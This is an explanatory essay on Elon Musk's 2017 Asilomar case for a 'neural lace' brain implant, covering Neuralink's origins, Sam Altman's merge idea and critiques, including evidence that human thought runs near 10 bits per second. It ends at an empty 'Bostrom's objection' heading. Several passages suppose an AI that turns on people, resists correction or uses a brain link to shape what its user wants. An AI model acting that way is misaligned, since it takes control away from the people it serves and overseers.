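# Elon Musk's case for a "neural lace" at the Beneficial AI 2017 superintelligence panel

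## The Asilomar panel and what Musk said

"Neural lace" is Elon Musk's name for an implant that would link the human brain closely to computers. It would be a brain-computer interface (BCI), a device that reads or stimulates brain activity so that a brain and a computer can exchange signals. Most BCI work aims to help people with paralysis or other injuries, but Musk, the chief executive of Tesla and SpaceX, wants an implant for everybody. He thinks people will need it to keep a place in a world with superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than the best humans in practically every field. He made this case on 7 January 2017 at a conference in Asilomar, California. Less than three months later, the public learned that he had a company, Neuralink, to build the implant.

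The proposal is one answer to what researchers call the control problem, which is how to make sure that an AI more capable than people does what people want. Most answers concern the design of the AI, but Musk would have people merge with AI so closely that the two act as one system. He also calls this symbiosis.

### The conference and the panel

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from AI and other technologies, held the conference as the sequel to one in Puerto Rico in 2015. Conn (2017), in *Beneficial AI 2017*, lists five sponsors: Alexander Tamas, the Center for Brains, Minds, and Machines, the Open Philanthropy Project, Jaan Tallinn and Musk. Tallinn and Musk also sat on the panel. Musk had given the institute $10 million in 2015, according to Metz (2018), in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*. That year he also helped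 create OpenAI, then a non-profit AI laboratory.

The conference was private. One attendee wrote in Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* that conference policy discouraged blow-by-blow accounts of who said what. The Future of Life Institute posted videos only where the speaker approved. It posted this one, and its *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017) directed readers to it on 2 February. The public therefore knows Musk's remarks mainly from the recording and the outlets that quoted it.

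The panel was part of a Saturday afternoon session titled "Superintelligence: Science or fiction?". Shane Legg of DeepMind, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave talks first. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist, then moderated a panel of nine: Musk; Bostrom; Tallinn; Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind; Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, by then at Google; the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bart Selman; the philosopher David Chalmers; and the author and neuroscientist Sam Harris. The programme listed two questions for them: if people succeed in building human-level AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI as able as a human across the board), what are the likely outcomes, and what would we like to happen? A separate panel afterwards discussed the technical research agenda.

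### What Musk said

Tegmark began with quick polls. When he asked whether superintelligence was possible, each panellist said yes until Musk, who said "No". Metz describes knowing laughter, because everyone in the room understood that Musk thought it both possible and very dangerous.

Musk's serious view was that if an AI became as smart as "the smartest most inventive human", it could be "only a matter of days" before it was smarter than all of humanity together. The Marketing AI Institute's *What Elon Musk, Nick Bostrom and Demis Hassabis Think* has the fullest version of the remark. Musk said "could", so he was describing a possibility rather than setting a date.

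Musk's main contribution began 33:15 into the recording, according to timestamps in the online magazine Big Think. He asked what world people would like to be in, given that there will be digital superintelligence. He saw only two directions, superintelligence or the end of civilisation, so the topic worth discussing was what kind of superintelligent future it would be.

At 33:56, in a passage that Big Think quotes in another article, Musk argued that a person with an internet link has more power than the President of the United States had thirty years earlier. That person, he said, can look up almost anything and reach millions of people at once. "So everyone is already superhuman, and a cyborg." On this view, people with phones and computers have already joined with machines, so nobody has to decide whether to do it.

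At 35:05, Musk described the mind as layers. He said the limbic system, a set of deep brain structures involved in emotion and drives, and the cortex, the outer sheet that does most planning and language, work together well because the bandwidth between them is good. Bandwidth is the amount of data a connection can carry per second. He counted computers as a third layer, the "digital tertiary layer", and said the bandwidth to it is low. A rough transcription in the Trustless Computing Association's *AI leaders agree on urgent need for global governance and oversight* adds that he thought the constraint was worst for output, from the person to the machine. He proposed "a high bandwidth interface to the cortex", which would make the digital layer "more fully symbiotic with the rest of us".

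By 36:38 he was describing the result as an AI "tied to our consciousness, tied to our will", and to the sum of everyone's individual wills. He said that since everyone would have it, the playing field would stay fairly level and the outcome would be "probably more egalitarian than today". He worried that otherwise a small group would have such powers to itself, and its members would become "dictators" with "dominion over Earth".

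Near the end, at 51:30, he reduced all this to two conditions, solving the bandwidth constraint between brain and machine and democratising AI. He quoted the historian Lord Acton as saying that "freedom consists of the distribution of power and despotism in its concentration". As long as anyone who wants AI powers can have them, Musk said, and people have "something faster than meat sticks to communicate with" ("meat sticks" presumably means fingers), "then I think the future will be good".

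Besides advocating the implant, Musk told the panel that AI would need government regulators, though he disliked saying so and found them "a bit of a buzzkill".

### The argument in steps

Musk was speaking off the cuff, and his remarks mix descriptions of the world with wishes about it. Put in order, they make this argument:

1. An AI that equals the most inventive human could surpass all of humanity within days. This is a claim of fact, in the form of a forecast.
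2. Civilisation will either reach superintelligence or end. This too is a forecast, and a sweeping one, since it leaves no room for a world that stops short of superintelligence and carries on.
3. Phones and computers already serve as a third layer of the mind. What these devices let people do is a matter of fact. Whether to count them as part of the person is a choice of description.
4. The connection between brain and computer is narrow, above all in the outward direction, and this is what holds people back. This is a claim of fact, and researchers can measure a good deal of it.
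5. An implant in the cortex can widen the connection enough for brain and computer to work as one. This is a claim of fact about future engineering.
6. AI with such a connection will be tied to human will. This is a hope.
7. If everyone can have the AI and the implant, power will stay spread out and society will become more equal. This is a hope as well, and it depends on an "if" that no implant can supply.
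8. A good future therefore needs a direct neural interface and widely shared AI.

The argument is weakest in the move from the fifth step to the sixth. The claims about bandwidth concern how much data passes between a person and a machine, while the claim about will concerns which of the two is in charge. A higher-bandwidth connection would give a person finer control over an AI, but it would also give the AI more influence over the person, and Musk did not explain on the panel why the first effect should outweigh the second.

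He was also inconsistent about how strong his conclusion was. At 35:05 he described the two conditions as "needed" for a future that people would "most likely" call good. At 51:47 he treated them as enough to guarantee a good future. The second claim is much harder to defend because, unlike the first, it rules out other requirements, such as the regulators he had asked for.

Timing is another difficulty, and it follows from the argument itself. If an AI can go from human level to far beyond humanity in days, nobody will have time to develop, test and implant anything, so the implants would have to be in wide use before the AI reached human level.

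Musk's third step, that people with phones are cyborgs, has some support from a related idea that was already established in philosophy. Chalmers, one of its originators, was on the panel. The conference's booklet of biographies, also called *Beneficial AI 2017* (2017), credits him with the "extended mind", the view that technology extends the mind into the world. This view does not support Musk's later steps, since a notebook or a phone can be part of someone's mind in this sense without any wire to the cortex.

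### What the other panellists answered

According to the Marketing AI Institute, everyone on the panel except Bostrom and Musk said superintelligence would actually arrive. Bostrom said "probably", and Musk was joking again. Harris added that only a catastrophe or some other world-changing event would prevent it.

They disagreed about speed. 33rd Square

A technology blog reported in *A Super-Powered Panel Discusses Superintelligence* (2017) that the consensus was a gap of years between human-level AI and superintelligence, and that Musk was playing to the crowd. The Marketing AI Institute heard a wider split, with several panellists expecting years and others expecting days. Selman questioned the idea of a single threshold. He said AI would pass human ability in a number of areas, "but not in all at the same time", and that the process would be uneven. If he is right, Musk's first step needs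 rewording, because there may be no single moment when an AI equals the most inventive human, from which to count the days to superintelligence. Kurzweil expected the moment to be hard to notice because people would argue over whether the AI was real AGI, and by the time they stopped, it would have been around for a few years.

Harris objected that people who take comfort in superintelligence being 50 or 100 years away are assuming that this is enough time to learn how to build it safely.

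The second question was what the panellists would like to happen, and the quoted answers are mostly about institutions. Hassabis wanted the leading developers to agree on safety procedures, and perhaps even to spend three years verifying a system before going on. He called coordination the core challenge, because a race to the finish would tempt people to cut corners. Bostrom thought the pace of AI progress was hard to change, so he hoped that whoever reached superintelligence first would have enough of a lead to slow down for a few months during the transition.

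The Trustless Computing Association's transcription also attributes to Bostrom the idea that AI might advance slowly only if a single project were able to stop and think, which perhaps favored keeping AI restricted and "unified". This is nearly the opposite of Musk's second condition, since Musk feared concentrated power and wanted AI in everyone's hands. The case for restriction starts from the fear of a race, and a race gets worse as more people can join it. Both fears are reasonable, but a policy that eases one tends to worsen the other.

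Kurzweil doubted that technology could settle the matter. He said that even if engineers built the safest and most beneficial AI possible, the outcome would be bad if the political system then turned totalitarian. He also held that making human-level AI ethical is the same problem as making humans ethical. Kurzweil did not direct this point at Musk's sixth step, but it weakens that step, because an AI tied to human will is only as good as that will.

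An audience member pressed Musk's point about sharing. The transcription garbles the speaker's name, but he was from MIT and was almost certainly the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the conference's organisers. He asked whether AI tends towards winner-take-all outcomes, in which whoever is ahead pulls further ahead, and what mechanisms could spread the prosperity Musk had in mind. In his quoted remarks, Musk says that everyone would have the technology but does not propose a mechanism for spreading the prosperity.

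Sharing the benefits of AI was a popular aim at Asilomar. The conference produced 23 principles, which 33rd Square reprints. They include the principles that AI should "benefit and empower as many people as possible" and that superintelligence should serve all humanity rather than one state or organisation. None of the 23 mentions connecting brains to computers.

### Where "neural lace" comes from

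"Neural lace", the phrase most often attached to Musk's proposal, may not have come up on the panel. In the passages that Big Think, the Marketing AI Institute and the Trustless Computing Association quote, he speaks of a "direct neural interface" and a "high bandwidth interface to the cortex" but does not use the phrase. These are extracts, so he may have used it elsewhere in the discussion.

He had certainly used them before. The term comes from Iain M. Banks, the Scottish novelist who wrote the Culture science fiction series. ScienceAlert describes a neural lace as a mesh that grows into the brain after implantation and allows its owner's neurons to be programmed and enhanced.

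Musk discussed the neural lace publicly in early June 2016 at the Code Conference, a gathering of technology executives in California. He was talking about the prospect that people might become something like pets to a superintelligence. "I don't love the idea of being a house cat, but what's the solution?" he said, and suggested that the best one might be to add an AI layer to the brain. He granted that brain surgery would be risky and imagined injecting the mesh into the jugular vein instead, so that the bloodstream would carry it to the brain. *Tech CEOs Declare This the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a Reuters story published by Fortune, summarized his message as people needing "neural laces" to keep up with godlike computers. On 4 June Musk wrote on Twitter that creating a neural lace was "the thing that really matters for humanity to achieve symbiosis with machines".

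Musk had been making nearly all of the Asilomar argument for at least seven months before the January panel. Digital Trends quotes a longer version of his earlier remarks about an AI layer, in which he says that the digital layer would sit above the cortex and work with the rest of the person as the cortex works with the limbic system. "We're already cyborgs," he adds, but people are "I/O bound", or limited by input and output. In an interview with the start-up investor Y Combinator the same year, excerpted in *Merging with AI* on the fan site Musk Wiki, he spoke of improving "the neural link between your cortex and the digital extension of yourself".

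### When Neuralink began

Musk had already started Neuralink by the time of the panel, though Metz writes that he unveiled it "a few months later". *Elon Musk's New Startup Wants to Merge Human Brains With Computers* (2017), a Reuters story published by Fortune, reports that the company registered in California as a "medical research" company in July 2016. Beltran (2025), in *The top power players at Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain tech startup*, also says that Musk launched it in 2016, with seven scientists and one engineer. BNN Bloomberg (2022) dates its beginning to late 2016 and early 2017. Both dates could be right if the company was registered some months before the team came together.

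Soon after the panel, in January 2017, people acting for Musk approached Pedram Mohseni and Randolph Nudo, two researchers who owned the name "NeuraLink". They sold it without realising who the buyer was, according to The Daily's *Meet the guys who sold “Neuralink” to Elon Musk*. In February, the Neuralink executive Jared Birchall wrote to San Francisco's planning department about the company's plans, according to Timelines Wiki. That month Musk said publicly that a high-bandwidth interface to the brain might solve "the control problem and the usefulness problem", TNW (2017) reported. The Wall Street Journal broke the news of the company on 27 March, 79 days after the panel, and Musk confirmed it the next day.

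When Musk told the panel that a good future needed a direct neural interface, he already owned a company for making one. He doesn't mention it in any of the quoted passages. He therefore had a commercial interest in one of his two conditions. This does not make his argument wrong, and he had been making it in public before the company registered.

Two members of Neuralink's founding team, Philip Sabes and Paul Merolla, also attended the Asilomar conference. Conn's caption to the group photograph names them both, and the programme scheduled the photograph for Friday morning, the day before the panel. The photograph does not show whether they had joined the company by then. The Journal reported in late March that Neuralink had hired leading academics only "in recent weeks", but it did not date each hire.

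## The case for merging with AI, and the case against

Musk hoped an interface might solve two different problems, control and usefulness. Fortune reported that he mentioned them together at the World Government Summit in Dubai, the month after the Asilomar panel. Control concerns who is in charge, and usefulness concerns what people would have left to contribute once AI does most things better. A valued employee is useful without being in charge, and people may still obey an old king who can no longer do anything useful.

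### Staying useful

In Dubai Musk said that self-driving vehicles could put 12 to 15 per cent of the world's workforce out of work over 20 years, and that someone would have to find new roles for those people. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk says humans need to merge with machines* reports that he also contrasted computers, which communicate at "a trillion bits per second", with people typing on a phone at about 10. He worried that people are too slow for a fast AI to bother with. By 2024 he was saying that an AI would get "bored" waiting for a human's few bits per second, which he compared to "talking to a tree", Fortune (2024) reported.

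A faster link makes people useful only if they have something to send that the AI lacks, and the best candidate is what they want. In Musk's model of the mind, the cortex is far cleverer than the limbic system, yet spends much of its effort getting the limbic system what it wants, such as food and company. In his fullest account, given in 2017 interviews for the Wait But Why post *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*, the AI layer would serve the cortex in the same way. If engineers could build that, people would stay useful by giving the AI its purposes, as hunger does for the cortex. This is the most attractive idea in the proposal, because the human brain already has a clever system that serves a simpler one.

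### Keeping control

Musk's argument about control also depends on bandwidth. He told Wait But Why that if the link is slow, people will be only weakly integrated with AI, and the AI will act independently of them. The more separate the AI is, he argued, the more it is "other" and "the more likely it is to turn on us". A tight enough link would prevent this by making the AI part of the person. In a tweet on 23 April 2017, quoted by Fortune, he wrote that the aspiration for Neuralink was "to avoid AI becoming other".

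Musk's argument has some merit. The designers of an ordinary AI have to train its goals in advance and hope they got them right. An AI with a fast link to its user could continually check what the user wants, and the user could correct it immediately. More human guidance per second would help under almost any theory of how to make AI safe.

Musk also argued that merging would spread control of AI among many people. He imagined billions of "human-AI symbiotes" making decisions about the future together. IBTimes UK reported that he told Y Combinator nobody would need to fear an "evil dictator AI", because people would collectively be the AI. In 2018 he told Axios, as quoted in *Elon Musk*, that Neuralink's long-term aim was a "democratization of intelligence", so that it would not be "monopolistically held in a purely digital form by governments and large corporations". He told Wait But Why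 that it's great if everyone comes from Krypton, but a lone Superman with Hitler's personality is a problem.

The Superman argument depends on many powerful people being able to restrain one bad one. They can when defence is about as easy as attack, but not when a single person can do harm that the others cannot undo, as with an engineered disease. In that case, every additional Superman adds to the danger. Musk's aim of avoiding a monopoly is still a good one, but distributing power equally does not by itself make that power safe.

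Musk made a more modest case for the implant when Tim Urban of Wait But Why pointed out that even a person with a whole-brain interface would think far more slowly than a computer. Musk agreed that more bandwidth would not solve every problem, but called it "directionally correct" and asked why anyone would go in any other direction.

### Kurzweil's and Altman's versions

Ray Kurzweil, who sat on the panel with Musk, has predicted for years that people will connect the neocortex to computers in the cloud. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he expects this to happen in the 2030s. Musk wants the link as a defence, whereas Kurzweil sees it as the next stage of a process that began when evolution enlarged the neocortex. Kurzweil thinks the link would add more layers of the same kind of thinking, and that most of that thinking would eventually happen outside the skull.

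Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, makes a case closer to Musk's in his 2017 essay *The Merge*. He argues that if two species both want to be dominant and only one can be, they will fight, so a merge is "probably our best-case scenario". He wants "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else". The merge could mean electrodes in the brain, or it could mean that everyone becomes close friends with a chatbot, so it need not involve surgery.

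Altman thinks the merge has already begun, but his examples suggest that it can go ahead without making people and machines one team. "Our phones control us and tell us what to do when," he writes. He says that social media feeds determine how people feel, and that the algorithms behind them optimize for whatever goals their creators set, in ways no human could work out. He found them very hard to resist and became badly addicted to the internet. In these examples, people lose control as they become more entangled with machines.

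Hudson (2017), replying to the essay on a personal blog, pointed out another gap in Altman's account, which "assumes the machines will want to bring us with them". Merging would end a conflict between two species only if both sides gained by it. Humans would plainly gain, but it is unclear what a far more capable AI would gain from a slow human partner, unless its makers had already given it a reason to care about people.

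Altman still holds the idea but now puts it more softly. In June 2025 he wrote that "the merge happens slowly", TechRadar reported. The Nation (2026) contrasts his 2017 essay with his more recent statement that OpenAI wants to build tools to "augment and elevate people, not entities to replace them".

Altman has also co-founded a company to build the link, Merge Labs. OpenAI, which he runs, announced on 15 January 2026 that it was investing in the company's first large funding round. Bloomberg put the round at $252 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026), which also lists Bain Capital and the video-game entrepreneur Gabe Newell among the reported investors. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman raises $252 million for brain computer interface venture* ranks Merge Labs second to Neuralink in funding among American BCI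 efforts, though its work is still early research. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) describes the mission as "bridging biological and artificial intelligence" and says that Altman is a co-founder "in a personal capacity".

### Musk's position in late 2026

Musk still makes the bandwidth argument. In September 2026 he told the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV that people can send at most about 100 bits per second, and that any technology that speeds up human communication will improve the alignment between people and machines. He used the tree comparison again. The report, 每经网's *下一个10年押注人类带宽 马斯克布局生物增强* (2026), is a short Chinese summary, but it includes Musk's remark that the link would be too slow even if the AI were friendly and willing to serve. By that account, the implant would help a friendly AI understand people but would not make an AI friendly in the first place.

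A month later he told his biographer Walter Isaacson what that something might be. According to *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), an abridged Chinese translation on the news site Huxiu (虎嗅网), Musk said that people will lose the ability to give binding orders to a system thousands or millions of times more capable than they are. He expected it to treat them roughly as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve. He proposed training AI to seek the truth and be curious, reasoning that a curious AI would find a thriving humanity more interesting than an empty universe. He also proposed that rival laboratories test each other's models a week before release.

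On 1 December 2026, Musk said in a Tablet magazine podcast that the future he likes best is the one in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, where superintelligent AIs act as friendly guardians and help people flourish. He got the idea of a neural lace from the same novels, but he now emphasizes the guardian AIs.

Musk's position has changed, though perhaps less suddenly than it seems. In 2017 he argued that people would keep control of AI because they would *be* the AI. In 2026 he expects them to lose control of it and hopes that it will be kind. He has not given up on the implant, but his argument about control no longer depends on it. His pessimism predates the 2017 panel. Arena's *The Silicon Man* quotes an August 2014 tweet in which he hoped that humanity was not merely the "biological boot loader" (the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to a larger one) "for digital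 superintelligence". He called that outcome "increasingly probable", and he repeated the thought in April 2025.

### The AI part still needs good goals

The most basic objection to merging is that a connection carries signals but does not give the two sides the same goals. If the AI half of a merged system pursues a goal that the human half does not share, the conflict continues within one person. Altman's trouble with the internet is a mild example, since it came from his close integration with the algorithms.

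Musk's best reply is again to compare the AI layer to the limbic system. Parts of the brain also have conflicting drives, and people manage. But the cortex and the limbic system evolved together in one body, and neither can survive without it. The AI layer in Wait But Why's account is a customised system in the cloud, which could presumably run without its user. It has no built-in stake in the user's survival, so its makers would have to give it one, which is the same control problem.

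A defender could say that nobody needs to get the goals right in advance if people can correct the AI continuously. This is a better reply, and close to what Musk said in September 2026. It works for an AI that accepts correction, but one that doesn't could use the same link to change what the user asks for. The link therefore makes a badly behaved AI more dangerous, even though it makes a well-behaved one more helpful.

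Musk's proposal also would not stop a company or government from running the same software without a person attached. That version would be faster than merged people because it would not have to wait for a human. Merged people might band together to police such systems, but they would still be at a speed disadvantage.

### Surgery as a survival plan

Stuart Russell, another of the Asilomar panellists, objects to the plan as a whole. In *Human Compatible* (2019) he suggests that if people need brain surgery just to survive their own technology, they have probably made a mistake. He would rather change the machines, by building AI that is uncertain about what people want and therefore asks them, defers to them and allows them to switch it off.

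Musk would largely agree that building superintelligent AI is a mistake. In 2015 Wait But Why's author asked him whether he would join the effort to build it, and he answered, "My honest opinion is that we shouldn't build it." Two years later he said that his warnings had clearly had no effect, so he would have to help develop it in a good way. The implant is a second-best plan for a world that will not stop building AI. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap*, written by a supporter of merging, argues that development may continue because real limits on AI would need an "unprecedented degree of government surveillance and coercion". The essay predicts that society will take the risk instead, and expresses hope that "the accelerated fusion of man and machine" will help people keep their grasp on the world.

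As a second-best plan, merging with AI ought to be easier than Russell's remedy, but it looks harder. Russell's remedy would require a fairly small number of laboratories to build their systems differently. Musk's would require billions of people to have something put in their brains, and it would still need well-behaved AI. Merge Labs might remove the need for surgery, which would take away some of the force of Russell's remark, but people would still be under pressure to merge. Musk says that everyone who wants the AI layer could have it, but people would not have much choice if the alternative were to live like a house cat.

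### Whether the same person comes out

In *Artificial You* (2019), the philosopher Susan Schneider asks whether a person who merged with AI would survive the process, even if everything else went well. Many enthusiasts for merging hold that a person is a pattern of information and can move with that pattern to better hardware. Schneider doubts this because a pattern can be copied, and two copies cannot both be the one original person. A radical enhancement also changes the pattern, so even someone who accepts the theory needs to know how much change a person can survive. If merging changed the pattern more than that, it would replace the people it was supposed to save.

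The natural reply is that people do survive a great deal of change. They learn to read, grow old and recover from strokes, and we still consider them the same people. Musk's digital layer would be an addition that leaves the cortex in place. This reply seems right for a modest implant, since one that lets someone move a cursor threatens their identity no more than a pair of glasses does.

But Musk says a modest link would be pointless, because the AI would act independently. He needs a tight link, and the tighter it is, the more of the thinking the AI does and the stronger Schneider's worry becomes. That worry fully applies to Kurzweil's version, in which most of the thinking eventually happens outside the skull. Altman partly concedes the point when he writes that humans will be "the first species ever to design our own descendants", because a person's descendants are other people.

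In the December 2026 interview, Musk was asked whether someone with a completely rewritten genome would still be human, a question close to Schneider's. According to Huxiu, he said yes, provided that they were no different from an ordinary person in everyday dealings and behavioural tests. This does not settle Schneider's question, because someone could behave like a human without being the same human as before. A person who had successfully merged with AI would also fail Musk's test, because the purpose of merging is to make people much more capable than ordinary ones.

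### Who owns, updates and breaks into the implant

Musk promises equality in the sense that anyone who wants the technology can have it, but having a device doesn't mean controlling it. Billions of people own smartphones, yet a handful of companies decide what the software on them does. An implant's maker would have the same control over software connected to people's brains. It could change the AI layer overnight, raise the price of a service that users can no longer think without, or give their data to a government.

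Musk and Altman both promote merging, and both have companies building the brain interfaces and the AI it would require. Musk has Neuralink and the AI company xAI, which he has since combined with SpaceX. Altman has Merge Labs and OpenAI. In 2018 Musk feared that large corporations would monopolize intelligence. If everyone rented an AI layer from one of two corporations, intelligence would not be purely digital, but it could still be controlled by a duopoly.

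Wait But Why, which is otherwise enthusiastic, warns that brain interfaces could be hacked. Because an interface can put information in as well as take it out, a hacker might change someone's thoughts or vote without the person knowing. Even an ordinary crash would be worse than on other devices, because "you can't get a new head". The post responds that a giant "brain security" industry will grow up, and that new technology nearly always helps more people than it harms.

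That answer underrates a difficulty specific to merging, which is that the better the merge works, the harder it will be for the user to notice tampering. Musk wants the AI layer to feel like the self. "It's not some thing that you offload to, it's you," he says. A person can distrust a suspicious email because it comes from outside, but if the implant works as Musk hopes, a planted thought will feel the same as a genuine one.

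Lawmakers could bar any company from supplying both the implant and the AI, and give users the right to refuse an update or choose another AI. Engineers could build in a physical switch that cuts the incoming signal. These sensible defences would make Musk's promise of equality much more believable, but most of them require regulation in addition to the implant.

### A person who approves every decision

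Several of these objections would apply to a woman whose AI layer proposed her every decision, including what to eat, how to answer a colleague, and whom to vote for. If she approved or rejected each proposal in a second, she would get through 1,000 decisions a day in about 17 minutes. If she rejected one in a hundred, it would be unclear whether she or the AI was making the decisions.

One way to measure how much she and the AI each choose is to count bits of information. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit. Because she says yes 99 times in 100, her answers are easy to predict and carry only about 0.08 bits each on average, or some 80 bits over 1,000 decisions a day. If the AI picks each proposal from 16 equally plausible options, it contributes 4 bits per decision, or 4,000 bits a day, about fifty times as much as she does. By this count, the AI does nearly all of the selecting.

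The count ignores how much each choice matters, and one veto over something terrible may matter more than a thousand choices about lunch. It also leaves out where the AI's choices come from. If the AI layer has learned what she cares about, and would change its proposals if her concerns changed, then she is acting through a delegate. Similarly, a policy can still be a government minister's own when other people write the letters the minister signs.

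If the maker then sends out an update that tilts one proposal in fifty towards its own interests, that affects 20 decisions a day and more than 7,000 a year. Each tilted proposal is plausible, and she can't tell it from the rest in one second. She therefore approves these proposals at her usual rate, and the maker's will is carried out under her name.

Her approvals look the same in both cases and would feel the same to her, so approval can't be what makes the decisions hers. That depends on whether the proposals follow her wishes and whether she can find out when they stop doing so. For this she needs time to examine a proposal, a way to check the AI from outside, and enough practice at deciding alone that she could switch the layer off, and a faster link provides none of these.

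Present-day implants work the other way round. In September 2026 Neuralink showed a trial participant, Kenneth Shock, using his implant to tell his partner "I love you". According to The News International's *Elon Musk's Neuralink patient uses brain implant to say 'I Love You'* (2026), he started the system, thought the phrase and then confirmed it. The words began with him, and his confirmation checked the machine's output. However, OpenAI expects AI in future interfaces to "interpret intent" from "limited and noisy signals", and the noisier the signal, the more of the sentence the AI has to guess. A user could gradually move from Shock's position to the woman's while still pressing the same confirm button.

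## Whether the connection is what limits people

Musk's case for an implant depends on people thinking much faster than they can type or speak. If they do, a better connection would let them communicate more of their thoughts. Otherwise, an implant would replace typing but leave them about as slow as before.

His Dubai comparison, a trillion bits per second for a computer against about 10 for a person on a phone, also appears in The Independent and The Next Web's *Elon Musk is convinced we need to become machines* (2017), though only the trillion is a direct quotation. The comparison is uneven because the trillion is a bandwidth, the number of bits a fast data link can carry whether or not anyone has a use for them, while the 10 is an information rate, which includes only what a person chooses to say. Still, 10 was about right, and the two researchers who have done most to support that figure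 think it counts against his argument.

### How to measure an information rate

Any choice can be measured in bits, as in the example of the woman and her AI layer. Each extra bit doubles the number of equally likely options, so a choice among 1,024 such options carries ten bits. A more predictable choice among the same number of options carries fewer. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, called the average information in a choice its entropy: H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each option.

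Applying this to a person is awkward because the result depends on how finely one measures. Tracking a typist's fingers to the nearest micron would reveal an enormous variety of movements, nearly all of them meaningless. Zheng and Meister avoid this problem in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Neuron, published online December 2024) by considering only tasks with a criterion for success. In typing, hitting a different key counts because it changes the text, but hitting the same key a millisecond later does not count. They define the information as I = H(A) − H(A|C), where A is the person's possible actions and C is the task and the person's previous actions. The second term is the variation that the task does not explain, which is zero for someone who makes no errors.

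At five characters a word, an advanced typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute makes ten keystrokes a second. If all the keys on a 32-key keyboard were equally likely, each keystroke would carry five bits and the typist would produce 50 bits per second. But English is very predictable, and Shannon estimated in 1951 that it carries only about one bit per character, which reduces the rate to about 10 bits per second. Typists rely on this predictability and slow down drastically when copying random letters.

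By the same calculation, someone who types 40 words a minute on a phone sends about 3 bits per second, so Musk's figure was high for a phone.

### About ten bits per second in many tasks

Zheng told Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought* that she did not believe the result at first, so she searched through a century of research for exceptions. She and Meister ended up with a list that runs from laboratory experiments to competitive memory sports. Some of their estimates are:

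| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Pressing the key that matches a light | about 5 |
| Playing Tetris at the highest level | about 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Memorising a shuffled deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |
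| Recognising objects in a half-second glimpse | 30–50 |

These figures differ by a factor of ten, so "10 bits per second" is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. There are also reasons to discount several of the higher figures. The 39 for speech counts information in the sounds, and Zheng and Meister acknowledge that this includes much of the redundancy of language. At the level of words, the estimate falls to about 13, according to *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025). The reading figure assumes a fast reader. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model*, give 238 words a minute as the normal speed for non-fiction, or about 20 bits per second. The object-recognition figure comes from a 1956 experiment in which most people could name two of 16 drawings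 after half a second, which is too short to show much about the rate people can sustain.

Other measurements are lower. In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) estimated that people can select and prioritise information at 3 to 4 bits per second. They based the estimate on participants' accuracy as they varied how uncertain a stimulus was and how long people saw it.

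The senses take in vastly more. Zheng and Meister estimate that a single cone, one of the eye's colour-sensitive cells, can transmit about 270 bits per second. With six million cones, one eye has a capacity of about 1.6 billion bits per second, roughly a hundred million times the rate of behaviour. This comparison has the same flaw as Musk's, since it compares what a channel could carry with what someone uses. The retina also compresses the signal before it leaves the eye, so the optic nerve carries at most about 100 million bits per second. Even that is ten million times the rate of behaviour, so changing the estimates by a factor of two or three would not close the gap.

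### Fingers or thinking

So Musk and his critics agree on the number, but Musk attributes it to the fingers and Zheng and Meister attribute it to the brain. They quote a 2018 podcast interview in which Musk said of typing, "It's just too slow."

One reason is that people communicate at similar rates whichever muscles they use. Speaking English at a comfortable presentation pace of 160 words a minute conveys about 13 bits per second, compared with 10 for an expert typist, even though the human voice, unlike the fingers, evolved for communication.

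Blindfolded cubing separates thinking from moving more cleanly. A competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so identifying one takes 65 bits. In a record solve of 12.78 seconds, the competitor spent about 5.5 seconds looking, which means taking in 11.8 bits per second with hardly any movement required. Competitors tend to divide their time about equally between looking and turning, but turning should take much longer if hands were the bottleneck.

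Memory champions hardly use their hands while they learn. One record holder memorised a shuffled deck in 12.74 seconds and recalled it after a five-minute wait. A deck has about 2²²⁶ possible orders, so memorising one in that time works out to the 17.7 bits per second in the table.

This is good evidence that fingers are not the main limit. It is weaker evidence about thought itself, because cubing and card contests measure how fast people can take something in and store it. Zheng and Meister's evidence on pure thinking comes from the game Twenty Questions, in which a player silently picks a thing and others identify it with yes-or-no questions. Twenty answers can distinguish about a million things, so picking one in a few seconds comes to 10 bits per second or less. But this estimate counts only the player's final choice, not whatever the player thought about before making it.

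They also have an explanation for why people feel faster than they are, which they call the "Musk illusion". A person could have any one of about a thousand thoughts in the next second, and because all of them are available, they all seem to be happening, though people have only one at a time. Vision works the same way. A whole scene seems sharp because the eyes can turn to any part of it, though only the centre of gaze has fine detail.

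From this they make a testable prediction: Musk's brain would communicate with a computer through an implant at about 10 bits per second, so he "could just use a telephone". Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory who is named in the paper's acknowledgements, said in Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking* that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" the limit. He added that nobody really knows why it exists. Zheng and Meister consider noisy neurons, spare copies of neurons and the brain's evolution as a steering device, but find that none of these fully explains it. Without an explanation, nobody can say which interventions would leave the limit in place, so the prediction is harder to trust.

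Musk is right that typing on a phone is slow, though. Someone typing with their thumbs at 3 bits per second is communicating much more slowly than people can speak. But dictation already closes most of that roughly fourfold gap, and it doesn't require surgery.

### Bostrom's objection

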